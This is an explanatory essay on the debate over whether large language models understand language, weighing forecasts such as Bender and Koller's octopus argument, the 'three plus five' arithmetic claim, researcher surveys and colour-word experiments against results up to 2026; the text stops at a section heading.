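# Predictions about whether language models understand, and how they fared from 2019 to 2026

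## The two views and what would separate them

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Since about 2019, computer scientists, linguists and philosophers have argued over whether these programs understand language or only reproduce its patterns well enough to look as if they do. Some of the argument is philosophical and would continue whatever the models did. But people on both sides also made forecasts, such as whether more training data would cure a certain kind of mistake, or whether a system trained only on text could ever answer a certain kind of question. The models of 2026 are far stronger than those of 2019, and many of these forecasts have now been tested.

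### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", a decent model gives "be" the highest probability. To write a paragraph, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

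In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers run the network over text, often trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. Whenever the network gives the actual next token too low a probability, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the resulting base model as highly capable and hardly useful. It continues a text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

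So developers train it further. They show it sample answers to sample requests, and it picks up the form of a conversation. Then people rank several of its answers against each other, and the developers adjust the weights to favour the kind people preferred. Usually a second model, fitted to those rankings, scores the answers. The leading models now go through one more stage, in which they learn to write out long working before they answer. Developers reward them for the outcome, such as a correct final number or a program that passes its tests. These are usually called reasoning models. The written working helps because some problems need many steps in sequence, and a network that cannot finish them in one pass can do so if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. It is less clear that the working shows how the model got its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that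 models sometimes reach correct answers through invalid steps.

These later stages matter because many early claims concerned a pure language model, one trained only to predict strings, with no images, human ratings, tools or rewards. If ChatGPT does something that a critic thought impossible for a pure model, the critic can fairly answer that ChatGPT isn't one. But the critic then can't also say that ChatGPT only predicts the next word, since that describes only the first stage of its training. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy, and they find a second mistake in it, treating what a system learned from as a complete account of what it now does.

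The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued that human ratings can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, because raters reward factual accuracy, but that text prediction alone does not obviously do so. Defenders who rely on this argument concede a good deal about models trained only to predict text.

It helps to say which system a claim is about. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a general type of architecture, one particular trained model, that model with live access to tools such as the web, and the model together with the person who prompts it. "Language models cannot do this" is a claim about the whole type, but the evidence for it nearly always comes from tests on a few trained models.

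### The deflationary and the inflationary view

The two views take their names from philosophy. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines inflationism as the view that at least some attributions of mentality to language models are accurate or appropriate, and deflationism as the denial of this. Applied to language, the inflationary view is that at least some descriptions of language models as understanding it are correct, and the deflationary view is that none are. A single correct description would therefore establish the inflationary view and refute the deflationary one.

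Few people hold either view about every aspect of mind. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whose 2020 octopus argument concerns a creature that knows a language only from intercepted messages, are deflationary about meaning, while Anders Søgaard is inflationary about it. Neither position requires an opinion on whether a model has wishes or feels pain. Grzankowski and colleagues name Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever as an exception because they defend AI cognition in general, though even they stay neutral on consciousness. Grzankowski and colleagues would themselves attribute beliefs and knowledge to a model in an undemanding sense, but they are much more cautious about experience.

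*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), the best-known account of the dispute, contrasts two views. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote that systems like Google's chatbot LaMDA "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued that a system trained on language alone would never come near human intelligence, even if trained until the heat death of the universe.

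Mitchell and Krakauer also explain why sceptics distrust high scores. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance on a test in which it had to pick the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then noticed that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they rewrote the test to remove this clue, BERT did roughly no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer conclude from cases like this that, at the scale of the newest models, any test may contain subtle correlations that allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. The worry is reasonable, but in its strongest form it would mean that the inflationary side could never use a test score as evidence.

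They end with three questions. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in language models? Do the models build something like human concepts, and do these improve with scale? If they don't, could their huge number of correlations serve the same purpose, as a nonhuman kind of understanding? Only the second question is plainly one for experiments. If talk of understanding is a category error, no test result bears on whether models understand, and the answer to the third question depends partly on what one calls understanding.

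An all-or-nothing standard makes the evidence even harder to use. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a machine either has a human capacity in full or lacks it, then any significant gap between machine and human proves that the machine lacks it, and contrary evidence is easy to attribute to memorised training text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) proposes a middle position, that current models have substantial "functional understanding in bounded domains" but nothing like human experiential understanding. By the definitions above, this view is mildly inflationary.

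### What researchers told surveys

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman, Parrish and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They asked whether respondents agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. The share was 67% for models also trained on images, sensor readings and similar data.

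The statement was only that "some" model with "enough" data "could" understand, so agreeing with it did not commit anyone to the view that the models of 2022 understood anything. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should use, so part of the disagreement was presumably about what the word means. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could measure understanding. Some respondents must therefore have thought that a model could learn to understand from text but that no text-only test would show it.

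The sample was small and overrepresented Americans. Mitchell and Krakauer give its size as 480, the number who finished the questionnaire, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues since 2019, about 5% of those eligible. Americans made up 58% of these respondents but 35% of the field's professional society, and they were much more likely to agree (61%) than Europeans (31%). Reweighting only for the American share, and treating everyone outside the United States as one group, lowers overall agreement from 51% to about 46%.

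In a later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 answers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent, yet only 36% ticked language understanding as something those systems lacked. Højer and colleagues interpret the 36% as a change since 2022, when opinion was evenly split. That may be right, but the 2022 question was about possible text-only models, while this one was about existing chatbots. An unticked box is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks the systems have the ability, since 47% did not tick embodiment as lacking even though ChatGPT has no body.

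Neither question about understanding was a forecast of what models would be able to do. People can think that models understand without expecting much of their abilities, or expect a lot while doubting that they understand. In the 2022 survey, 51% thought that a text-only model could understand language, but only 17% thought that scaling up established techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field, so at least about a third of respondents held the first view without the second. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is a prediction about engineering, though people sometimes quote it as a verdict on understanding.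 A person could make it while believing that today's models understand a great deal.

The opposite combination is just as coherent. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes people who accept that language models have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone, but who still deny that the models are intelligent. The philosopher Cheryl Chen, in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Someone who holds that view can expect a chatbot to pass every exam without changing their mind about whether it understands.

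### When the dispute is about more than a word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language used to describe them. William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving too, so that the trunk is always between them. People who argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel agree about who moved where and disagree only about the phrase "go round". One way to check whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed word and see if any disagreement remains.

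Huili Chen and colleagues have an example that fits language models better. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², ignores air resistance and gets 76%. Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply because it scores higher. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does, because of what is inside it. They agree on all the facts but disagree about what counts as understanding.

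If nobody can see inside the program and the two scientists disagree about which kind it is, they are disagreeing about a fact rather than the meaning of a word. They can test it with a time that is not in the table, which EQUATION can answer and LOOK-UP cannot. Much of the argument over language models is of this sort. The models are not literally tables, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But the more careful sceptics, as Millière and Buckner describe them, hold that the models do well close to their training examples and fail to generalise reliably far from them. People who think the models have learned general procedures expect them to generalise better. Each side can write down its prediction before anyone runs the test.

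A dividing prediction is likely to be true under one view and unlikely under the other, and somebody stated it before the result was known.

A prediction has to be stated in advance, because an explanation can nearly always be found afterward. If a model produces plausible chess moves, for example, one can explain them by noting that its training text may include thousands of recorded games. That explanation may well be right, but it counts as a prediction only if someone offered it before the model played.

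A prediction can test a view only if the view implies it, and many arguments don't meet this condition. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "just predicting the next token" is consistent with both shallow pattern matching and a general ability, so it doesn't imply anything about whether a model will cope when a question changes slightly. The prediction that the model will fail comes from the separate hypothesis of shallow matching. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, similarly criticize people who say "just" without specifying which capacity is supposed to be missing. Inflationary claims can be as empty, since "it understands" predicts very little until someone says what the model understands and what it should therefore be able to do.

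A prediction separates the two views only if one side makes it and the other denies it. The prediction that a model will sometimes say something silly fails this test, because people do too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah, and early or small models often did the same. An inflationist who compares models with people expects such lapses as much as any sceptic does. An isolated failure is therefore weak evidence unless the sceptic can show that a system with the capacity in question would be unlikely to make that mistake.

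### How far a result should move the odds

Probability theory gives a rule for this. Call the inflationary view I, the deflationary view D and the result R. Then

P(I | R) / P(D | R) = [P(I) / P(D)] × [P(R | I) / P(R | D)]

The odds after a result equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result on one view divided by its probability on the other. Suppose a model has a 0.8 probability of passing some test if the inflationary view is right and 0.2 if the deflationary view is right. The ratio is 4. If the model passes, someone who began at even odds on the inflationary view moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. A sceptic who began at 1 to 3, or 25%, moves to 4 to 3, or about 57%, so the gap between them narrows from 25 percentage points to about 23.

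If the deflationary side adds an auxiliary hypothesis, such as "the test questions were in the training data", and this raises the probability it gives to the model succeeding from 0.2 to 0.75, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.75, or about 1.07, and a success barely shifts the odds. The added hypothesis also makes a failure weaker evidence for the sceptic, as the table shows for someone who starts at 50%.

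| Result | Probability if inflationary view is right | Probability if deflationary view is right | Likelihood ratio | Belief in inflationary view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no side assumption | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Success, with side assumption | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 52% |
| Failure, no side assumption | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Failure, with side assumption | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 44% |

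Defenders argue the same way about failures. Models were bad at counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" for a long time, and defenders usually reply that the program receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", not as individual letters. The mistake is then likely on the inflationary view too, so it is almost no evidence against that view. The defence is good in this case because anyone can check how a model splits up its input.

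The numbers in the table are invented. Real ones would be rough judgements, and two people could reasonably disagree about them. One also cannot simply multiply the ratios from several results, because ten successes on near-copies of one problem count for little more than one success.

A side assumption also needs a probability of its own. Say that a model would pass with probability 0.95 if the questions had leaked into its training data and 0.2 if they had not. To get the deflationary figure up to 0.75, the chance of a leak has to be about 73%. If the examiners wrote the questions last week and kept them offline, so that a leak is perhaps 10% likely, the figure is only 0.275 and the ratio is back to about 2.9. (A leak would raise the inflationary side's 0.8 a little as well; the sum leaves that out.)

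## The octopus test and the sum "three plus five"

The best-known argument that language models don't understand language comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in July 2020, they argued that a system trained only on form, the observable marks of language, has no way to learn what those marks mean. The best-known language models at the time were BERT and GPT-2, the predecessor of OpenAI's GPT-3. Most of the paper is philosophical, but it also contains forecasts, and OpenAI had already published evidence against one of them when the paper appeared.

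### Why text is supposed to leave meaning out

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside language. They start from communicative intent, their term for what a speaker is trying to get across or bring about. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open, and the window is not language. Intents can also concern abstract things, such as a bank balance, or a situation the speaker has made up.

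In their notation, *E* is the set of expressions in a language, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and meaning is a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Each pair (*e*, *i*) matches an expression with an intent it can express. To understand *e* is to work out *i*. This takes more than knowing the language, because one expression can have many intents. "It's cold in here" may be a complaint about the heating or a request to shut the door. Bender and Koller therefore also give each expression a standing meaning, which stays the same across occasions. A listener works out the standing meaning from the words, then uses knowledge of the speaker and the situation to guess the intent.

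Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and things outside language. The training data of a pure language model contains only expressions. They argue that nobody can learn a relation from data that shows only one side of it, so a pure language model cannot learn meaning. By this argument, more data would not help, since it would all be of the same kind. They call the point a priori, meaning that it does not depend on any experiment.

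Most of the dispute is about the third step. It is false as a general rule, because one side of a relation can carry information about the other. Suppose a statistician has a list of the days on which a colleague brought an umbrella to work. Without seeing the weather, the statistician can infer from the list that there are two kinds of day and estimate how often one follows the other. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay by Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 survey of the field, makes this point with hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that infer unobserved states from the sequences they produce. Michael adds that such a learner must start by assuming the right kind of hidden structure. The statistician also still doesn't know which kind of day people call rainy. The two sides disagree about whether this missing knowledge is most of meaning or a small part of it.

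Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it. In an experiment by Patricia Kuhl, infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not after hearing the language on television or radio. Bender and Koller conclude that children need joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. This evidence seems weak for their argument. Television has pictures, so the Dutch children had more than form and still failed, which suggests that they lacked interaction. And how toddlers learn does not show what a very different learner could get from trillions of words.

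### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other text messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. After a long time, O can predict B's replies to A very accurately. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

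Small talk goes well because O can imitate the many similar messages A and B have exchanged. Then A invents a catapult for throwing coconuts, sends B detailed instructions, and asks how it worked and how to improve it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so the best it can do is send praise like B's for A's earlier inventions. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. Bender and Koller think that O cannot offer useful help and that the deception fails.

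The story resembles John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that his written answers pass for those of a native speaker. Searle argued that the man still does not understand Chinese. Bender and Koller make a bolder claim about behaviour, that a learner without meaning will eventually make mistakes that reveal the lack. Unlike Searle's view, which is compatible with any test result, theirs seems to rule some out.

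### What the paper excludes

The broadest of these claims is that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In the conference's online discussion, which Michael's essay quotes, Koller said that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" such a learner. The claim is that some such test exists, so a model that passes a hundred tests has not refuted it, because none of them may have been sensitive enough.

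Michael describes a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks a program to work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences that seem to need common sense. Someone asked what to conclude if a purely statistical system passed. Leora Morgenstern, a panelist who had helped to propose the challenge, replied that it would then not be the test its designers had thought it was. This was prescient, since researchers later found clues in the questions, as they did with BERT's test, and systems went on to score above 90% while still failing other tests of understanding. But, as Michael says, someone who always answered this way would be closed to all evidence.

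Bender and Koller expect O to fail partly because people constantly have new things to say about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But a program that doesn't know the meaning can apply a procedure instead of memorising, as EQUATION does with falling objects. Their argument therefore also needs the premise that no adequate procedure for conversation can be learned from text.

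The paper's other claims are narrower and easier to check. GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and Bender and Koller claimed that no pure language model could. They also claimed that a model trained only on Java code could not work out what a program outputs, and that a model trained separately on text and on unlabelled photographs could not answer questions about the photographs. They wrote that it would seem to contradict their thesis if translation systems trained without any translated sentences became as accurate as those trained on translations.

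They also exclude from the thesis any system that people train further on tasks such as reading comprehension, because the data for those tasks specifies relations between texts and so goes beyond form. The argument therefore does not cover ChatGPT and its rivals.

### Arithmetic

To illustrate the thesis, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five random continuations. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the fifth gave no answer. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

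They had tried this in December 2019. In May 2020, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described GPT-3, a much larger model of the same kind, trained only to predict text. OpenAI tested it on sums written as questions in ordinary English, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The results below are from *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022).

| Addition problems | Correct, no examples in the prompt | Correct, with examples in the prompt |
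|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 76.9% | 100.0% |
| Three digits | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| Four digits | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five digits | 0.65% | 9.3% |

Three plus five is easier than any of these. The writer Gwern Branwen also ran Bender and Koller's prompts through GPT-3 in 2020 and, according to Michael, got correct answers to the arithmetic.

GPT-3 got most two-digit sums right even when it was given no solved examples. This matters because solved examples could be seen as giving it more than form, since they showed it what to do. Bender and Koller discuss a similar cue, adding "tl;dr" to a text so that a model will summarise it, and allow that it may count as a training signal beyond form. Nor can GPT-3 have simply memorised the answers. There are about a million three-digit sums, and when OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of those it had used in the test, it found 17.

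Later evidence from *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) is cleaner because it covers four base models with no instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic. These models are about as close to pure language models as any large system gets. On simple addition, the two LLaMA 3 models scored 100%, OLMo 2 scored 99% and Gemma 2 scored 98.5%.

A defender could still argue that none of these models is pure, because web pages are full of sums printed next to their answers, and each one is a small piece of evidence about numbers. That may be sensible, but GPT-2 learned from web pages too, and Bender and Koller offered its failure as an example of what any pure model would do. The forecast was therefore wrong unless such sums make a model impure, in which case GPT-2 was never a test of the thesis.

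The experiments in *Modular Arithmetic* suggest that models add digit by digit, with separate internal pathways for the different positions. Even models that read a number such as 147 as a single token do this, so the way the text is split up does not explain it. It looks more like a procedure than a list of remembered answers. But *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), which studied how the small model Gemma-2-2b adds numbers of up to nine digits, found that it had not learned general rules, as the researchers had expected of a model that adds well. The steep fall in GPT-3's scores as the numbers get longer fits that finding. A sceptic can reasonably say that some models add by patchy methods, but not that pure language models cannot add.

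### The bear

Bender and Koller also tested the bear story on GPT-2. They wrote a prompt in which Robinson, chased by a bear and holding some sticks, asks a survivalist what to do, and had GPT-2 continue it. One continuation advised punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store, and another suggested strapping the sticks to the chest. They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks but not what the words mean.

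According to Michael, Gwern got reasonable-sounding advice out of GPT-3, though only after some work on the prompt. Michael thinks this misses the point of the example, because GPT-3 had almost certainly read official advice about bears, and approximately recalling it is different from thinking up a solution in a new situation. This is fair, but it also counts against the example itself. Advice about bears is common in English text, so the prompt was never a good test of whether a model can deal with something new. The catapult is better in this respect, since fewer people have written about it.

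Michael also objects that the GPT-2 experiments asked the model for something it had not been trained to provide. GPT-2 learned to continue web text, which includes many stories in which characters give bad advice or get their sums wrong. In one of the arithmetic samples, the wrong answer comes from a character in what looks like fan fiction about the film *Frozen*. A model that could add three and five might still produce that answer if it seemed a likely continuation of the story, so a wrong answer from a pure language model is ambiguous. A run of correct answers is harder to explain away, which makes the later arithmetic results more informative than the 2019 failures.

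A 2026 chatbot will give usable advice about an attacking bear, and will probably ask what kind it is, since the usual North American advice is to fight back against a black bear and play dead with a grizzly. But a chatbot is not a pure language model, so its answer is not evidence for or against the 2020 thesis.

### Running a Java program

For their other thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of any program's input or output. They ask the model to run a program. They admit that the test is ridiculous and unfair, and say that this is the point. Someone who has learned the meaning of a programming language knows how to execute code in it, and in their view the code alone doesn't contain that information.

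Colleagues had already pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub contains many unit tests, which are short checks that a function gives the right output for a certain input. The two conceded that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. They called this partial grounding.

Michael doubts that the learner needs any such equipment. Suppose a file defines a function *f* that doubles a number and adds one, and a later test states the value of *f*(3). A model predicting the next token has to produce 7, and to do this reliably for new functions, it has to work out what they do. The tests don't need to be marked as special, because they are part of the text the model has to predict. Other patterns in code also provide clues. For instance, programmers nearly always use whole numbers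 within a certain range to pick items out of a list, which is evidence about the results of the arithmetic that comes before. But Michael notes that programmers choose which cases to test, and if their choices are biased in a regular way, a learner might be unable to separate the bias from the rules of Java.

William Merrill and colleagues gave this question a mathematical form in 2021. Their learner can consult assertions, which are statements that two expressions have the same value. They asked whether it could build representations that match if and only if the values do. The learner can do this if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first expression equal to it, so "3 + 5", "2 × 4" and "8" all get the same representation. But in most programming languages, an expression's value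 can depend on where it occurs, as when *x* is 3 in one place and 9 in another. Merrill and colleagues showed that for some languages of this sort, no algorithm can build such representations.

Sceptics and defenders can both use this result, which proves that assertions are not enough in general but are enough for a certain class of languages. I would not put much weight on the negative half for actual models, since a problem that no algorithm can solve in every case may still be solvable in nearly all the cases that come up.

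In a small-scale experiment, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a model purely by next-token prediction on simple programs that move a robot around a grid. They preceded each program with a few examples of the grid before and after it ran. The training text never showed the grid partway through a run. Yet a simple classifier could identify these intermediate states from the model's internal activity, and it did so more accurately as training went on.

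Unlike the model in the Java example, Jin and Rinard's model saw inputs and outputs, so the result does not count against the original forecast. It does count against the escape clause, because the model learned to use the examples by predicting text, though Jin and Rinard had not equipped it to interpret them.

Recent coding systems are even less suitable as tests of the forecast. Developers train them on records of programs as they run and reward them when their code passes its tests, so the systems get the information that Bender and Koller said was missing. A strict test would require removing every unit test, every comment that mentions a result and every printed output from the training code. If the model then failed, that would support the 2020 claim, but it would be weak evidence about models that learn from code as people write it.

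### Translation

Bender and Koller themselves describe a result in translation that might count against their argument. They cite work by Guillaume Lample and colleagues on systems that learn to translate using separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them.

This can work because words have similar neighbours in different languages. A program places each English word at a point in a space of many dimensions, so that words used in similar ways lie close together, and does the same for French. The two clouds of points have roughly the same shape. If the program rotates one until it fits the other, "dog" lands near "chien". Dictionaries made this way are often more than 85% correct.

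Bender and Koller wrote that if systems that translate without examples became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. In the next sentence they concluded instead that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding. Nobody stating a dividing prediction can do this, because it protects the thesis from either result. If translation without examples stays poor, the thesis looks right, and if it becomes excellent, translation was never a sign of understanding. They at least said this openly before the result was known.

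Current language models do not provide a clean test. They translate between widely used languages well enough to compete with dedicated systems, but their training text includes many unlabelled translations, in sources such as bilingual websites and language textbooks.

### Replies to the argument

In a 2022 paper on meaning without reference, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill object to the octopus test's definition of meaning. Philosophers distinguish the referential side of meaning, which connects words to things, from the inferential side, which connects words to each other. Someone who knows that a widow is a woman whose husband has died, and can draw the right conclusions from that, knows a good deal of what "widow" means even if they can't pick one out in a crowd. On this view, a model can learn the inferential side from text, and the octopus story applies at most to the referential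 side.

Bender and Koller had anticipated part of this. They accept that a model may learn which words are similar, and call this a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill would call it a large part of meaning itself. Where the two sides agree about what the model can do and differ only over whether to call it meaning, the dispute is about how to use the word.

Anders Søgaard goes further in his reply. He thinks text alone can fix even what words refer to. People talk about a fairly stable world, so the relations among their words resemble the relations among the things they talk about. If the resemblance is close enough, there may be only one good way to match the words to the things, as with the English and French clouds.

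He also points out that the story overlooks something the octopus knows, which is when messages arrive. A word that turns up almost only at the start of the day probably has to do with morning, and words for storms and winter will cluster in the same way. So even O has a slight connection to the islands besides the text. He also thinks the catapult and bear examples test experience more than language. Many fluent English speakers couldn't help design a coconut catapult, and nobody concludes that they don't understand English.

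I find this last point convincing about the examples, but it also weakens the defenders' case, because if useless advice about a bear does not show a lack of understanding, then good advice does little to show understanding.

The most productive part of the exchange was about how much grounding a learner needs. Michael imagines that O has learned from the messages where every colour word falls on scales such as light to dark and warm to cool, without knowing what "light" or "warm" refers to. O then swims ashore and asks A to point out some examples of each. O can immediately use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land.

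Bender accepted something close to this in the conference discussion, saying that the patterns of language contain a lot of information and that "as soon as you can get a toe hold somewhere" one can in principle go a long way. If so, the claim that text contains no meaning becomes the much weaker claim that text lacks a starting point. Images, human ratings or even a few unit tests might supply one, and most systems now in use have at least one of these.

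### The parrot, and whether any of this was a forecast

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a paper on the dangers of large language models that gave the debate its most famous phrase, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means that chance plays a part). They wrote that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, based on how those forms tend to combine and not on what they mean. Much of the paper covers other subjects, such as environmental harm, bias and careless data collection.

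In *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through the central passage line by line. The passage opens by claiming that a language model produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of what the reader is thinking. These three claims are not equally easy to defend. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, defends the claim about intent and reads "model of the world" narrowly, so that what a language model has is a picture of how people write. But he finds the claim about the reader hard to accept, because an industry now uses human ratings to adjust these systems to an imagined reader. The claim about the world is the easiest to test by experiment, because researchers can look inside a model for an internal map or a game board.

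According to the 2021 passage, the text can't have been grounded in these things because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This repeats the 2020 paper's inference from what the data lacks to what the model lacks.

Bender and Mitchell both published updates on the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2026, and Bender also discussed it that year with the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she told the magazine that the phrase was meant only for language models that generate text, not for AI in general, and that it described fluent output without understanding and was not an insult. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), another interview with Bender, the editors discuss it as a metaphor. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, blames the confusion on the lack of a clear definition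 and concludes that the criticism is refuted on some readings and still valid on others. That seems right to me. The phrase may well be true as a claim about what a model intends, but the claim that a model can only recombine pieces of text it has seen does not fit a base model that gets nearly every simple sum right.

The octopus can be defended in a similar way. In the 2020 discussion, Bender wrote that the example was meant to show what was missing from O's input, not to settle whether O could fool A. Michael agrees, and calls the examples illustrative, not diagnostic. On this reading, the paper's argument rests on definitions, and whether a model adds correctly is irrelevant to it.

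The 2020 text partly supports this. The abstract includes the words "a priori", and the central thesis is about what can be learned, not about scores. But illustrating a definition doesn't require running GPT-2 ten times, and "any pure LM" is a generalisation about systems that did not yet exist. According to the passage on translation, a future measurement could also be a problem for the thesis.

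The arithmetic forecast followed from the thesis that a pure model cannot connect language to anything outside it, and the assumption that doing sums requires such a connection. Bender and Koller made that assumption because, as they put it, the words have to be interpreted into "the world of arithmetic". Since the forecast was false, either the thesis or the assumption is false, or both are. They can keep the thesis by giving up the assumption and saying about addition what they said about translation, that a system can do it without understanding it. This is consistent, but the thesis then implies less about behaviour than it did in 2020.

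In a more recent lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Bender made a claim that again sounds like a forecast. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to asking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Random guessing among the possible answers to a two-digit sum would be right less than 1% of the time, while the base models tested in 2025 were right at least 98.5% of the time on simple addition. The claim is therefore false if "by chance" refers to how often the answers are right, but if it means that the model is not trying to be right, no accuracy score could be evidence against it.

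## What text alone teaches about colour, space and objects

Sums are fairly easy to learn from text, because numbers are abstract and people write their sums down. Two other predictions concerned things that people see and touch.

### The photographs and the table

Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and a very large collection of photographs, with no captions or anything else to connect the two. An examiner then shows the model a picture and asks "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" In another question, someone has seen the picture and said "What a cute dog!", and the model has to mark the part of the picture that is cute. Bender and Koller think the model must fail, for the same reason they think no model can learn meaning from text alone.

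Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the other prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He said that text contains only a tiny part of what a machine needs to know about the world. For example, everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" trained on text was "never going to learn about this".

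Bender and Koller's argument concerns the kind of data, while LeCun's concerns the amount. LeCun also assumes that a model can learn a fact only if some text explains it, which is doubtful. In stories, people bump into tables and spill the drinks, or wheel in a trolley and then hand round the plates that were on it. A model predicting such sentences will do better if it learns that things move with whatever carries them. Experiments can test how much a model learns in this indirect way, and most of the early ones were about colour.

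### Colour words

People see orange as more like red than like blue. Inside a language model, each word corresponds to a vector, a long list of numbers, and researchers can check whether the vector for "orange" is also more like the one for "red" than the one for "blue". In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison for 18 common English colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three similar models trained only on text.

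Abdou and colleagues used CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. They ranked all the pairs of colours by similarity, once in CIELAB and once in each language model, and compared the rankings. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. When the colour words appeared in sentences, BERT and ELECTRA scored between 0.23 and 0.26 at their best layers. Violet's closest neighbours in BERT included purple, lavender and pink, as they do in CIELAB. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant.

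The models had learned something about colour from text, but not much, and simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23. Counts of which words occur near each other scored between 0.11 and 0.17.

In a second test, Abdou and colleagues predicted the CIELAB coordinates of colour samples from the vectors. BERT scored 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78, against 0.70 to 0.72 for the simple methods. These scores look much better than the first test's but are probably weaker evidence, because the researchers represented each sample by averaging the vectors of the names that 51 people had given it. If most people called a sample blue and a few called it purple, you could infer a lot about its colour from those proportions alone, and almost any set of distinct vectors would preserve them.

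### Directions from a few examples

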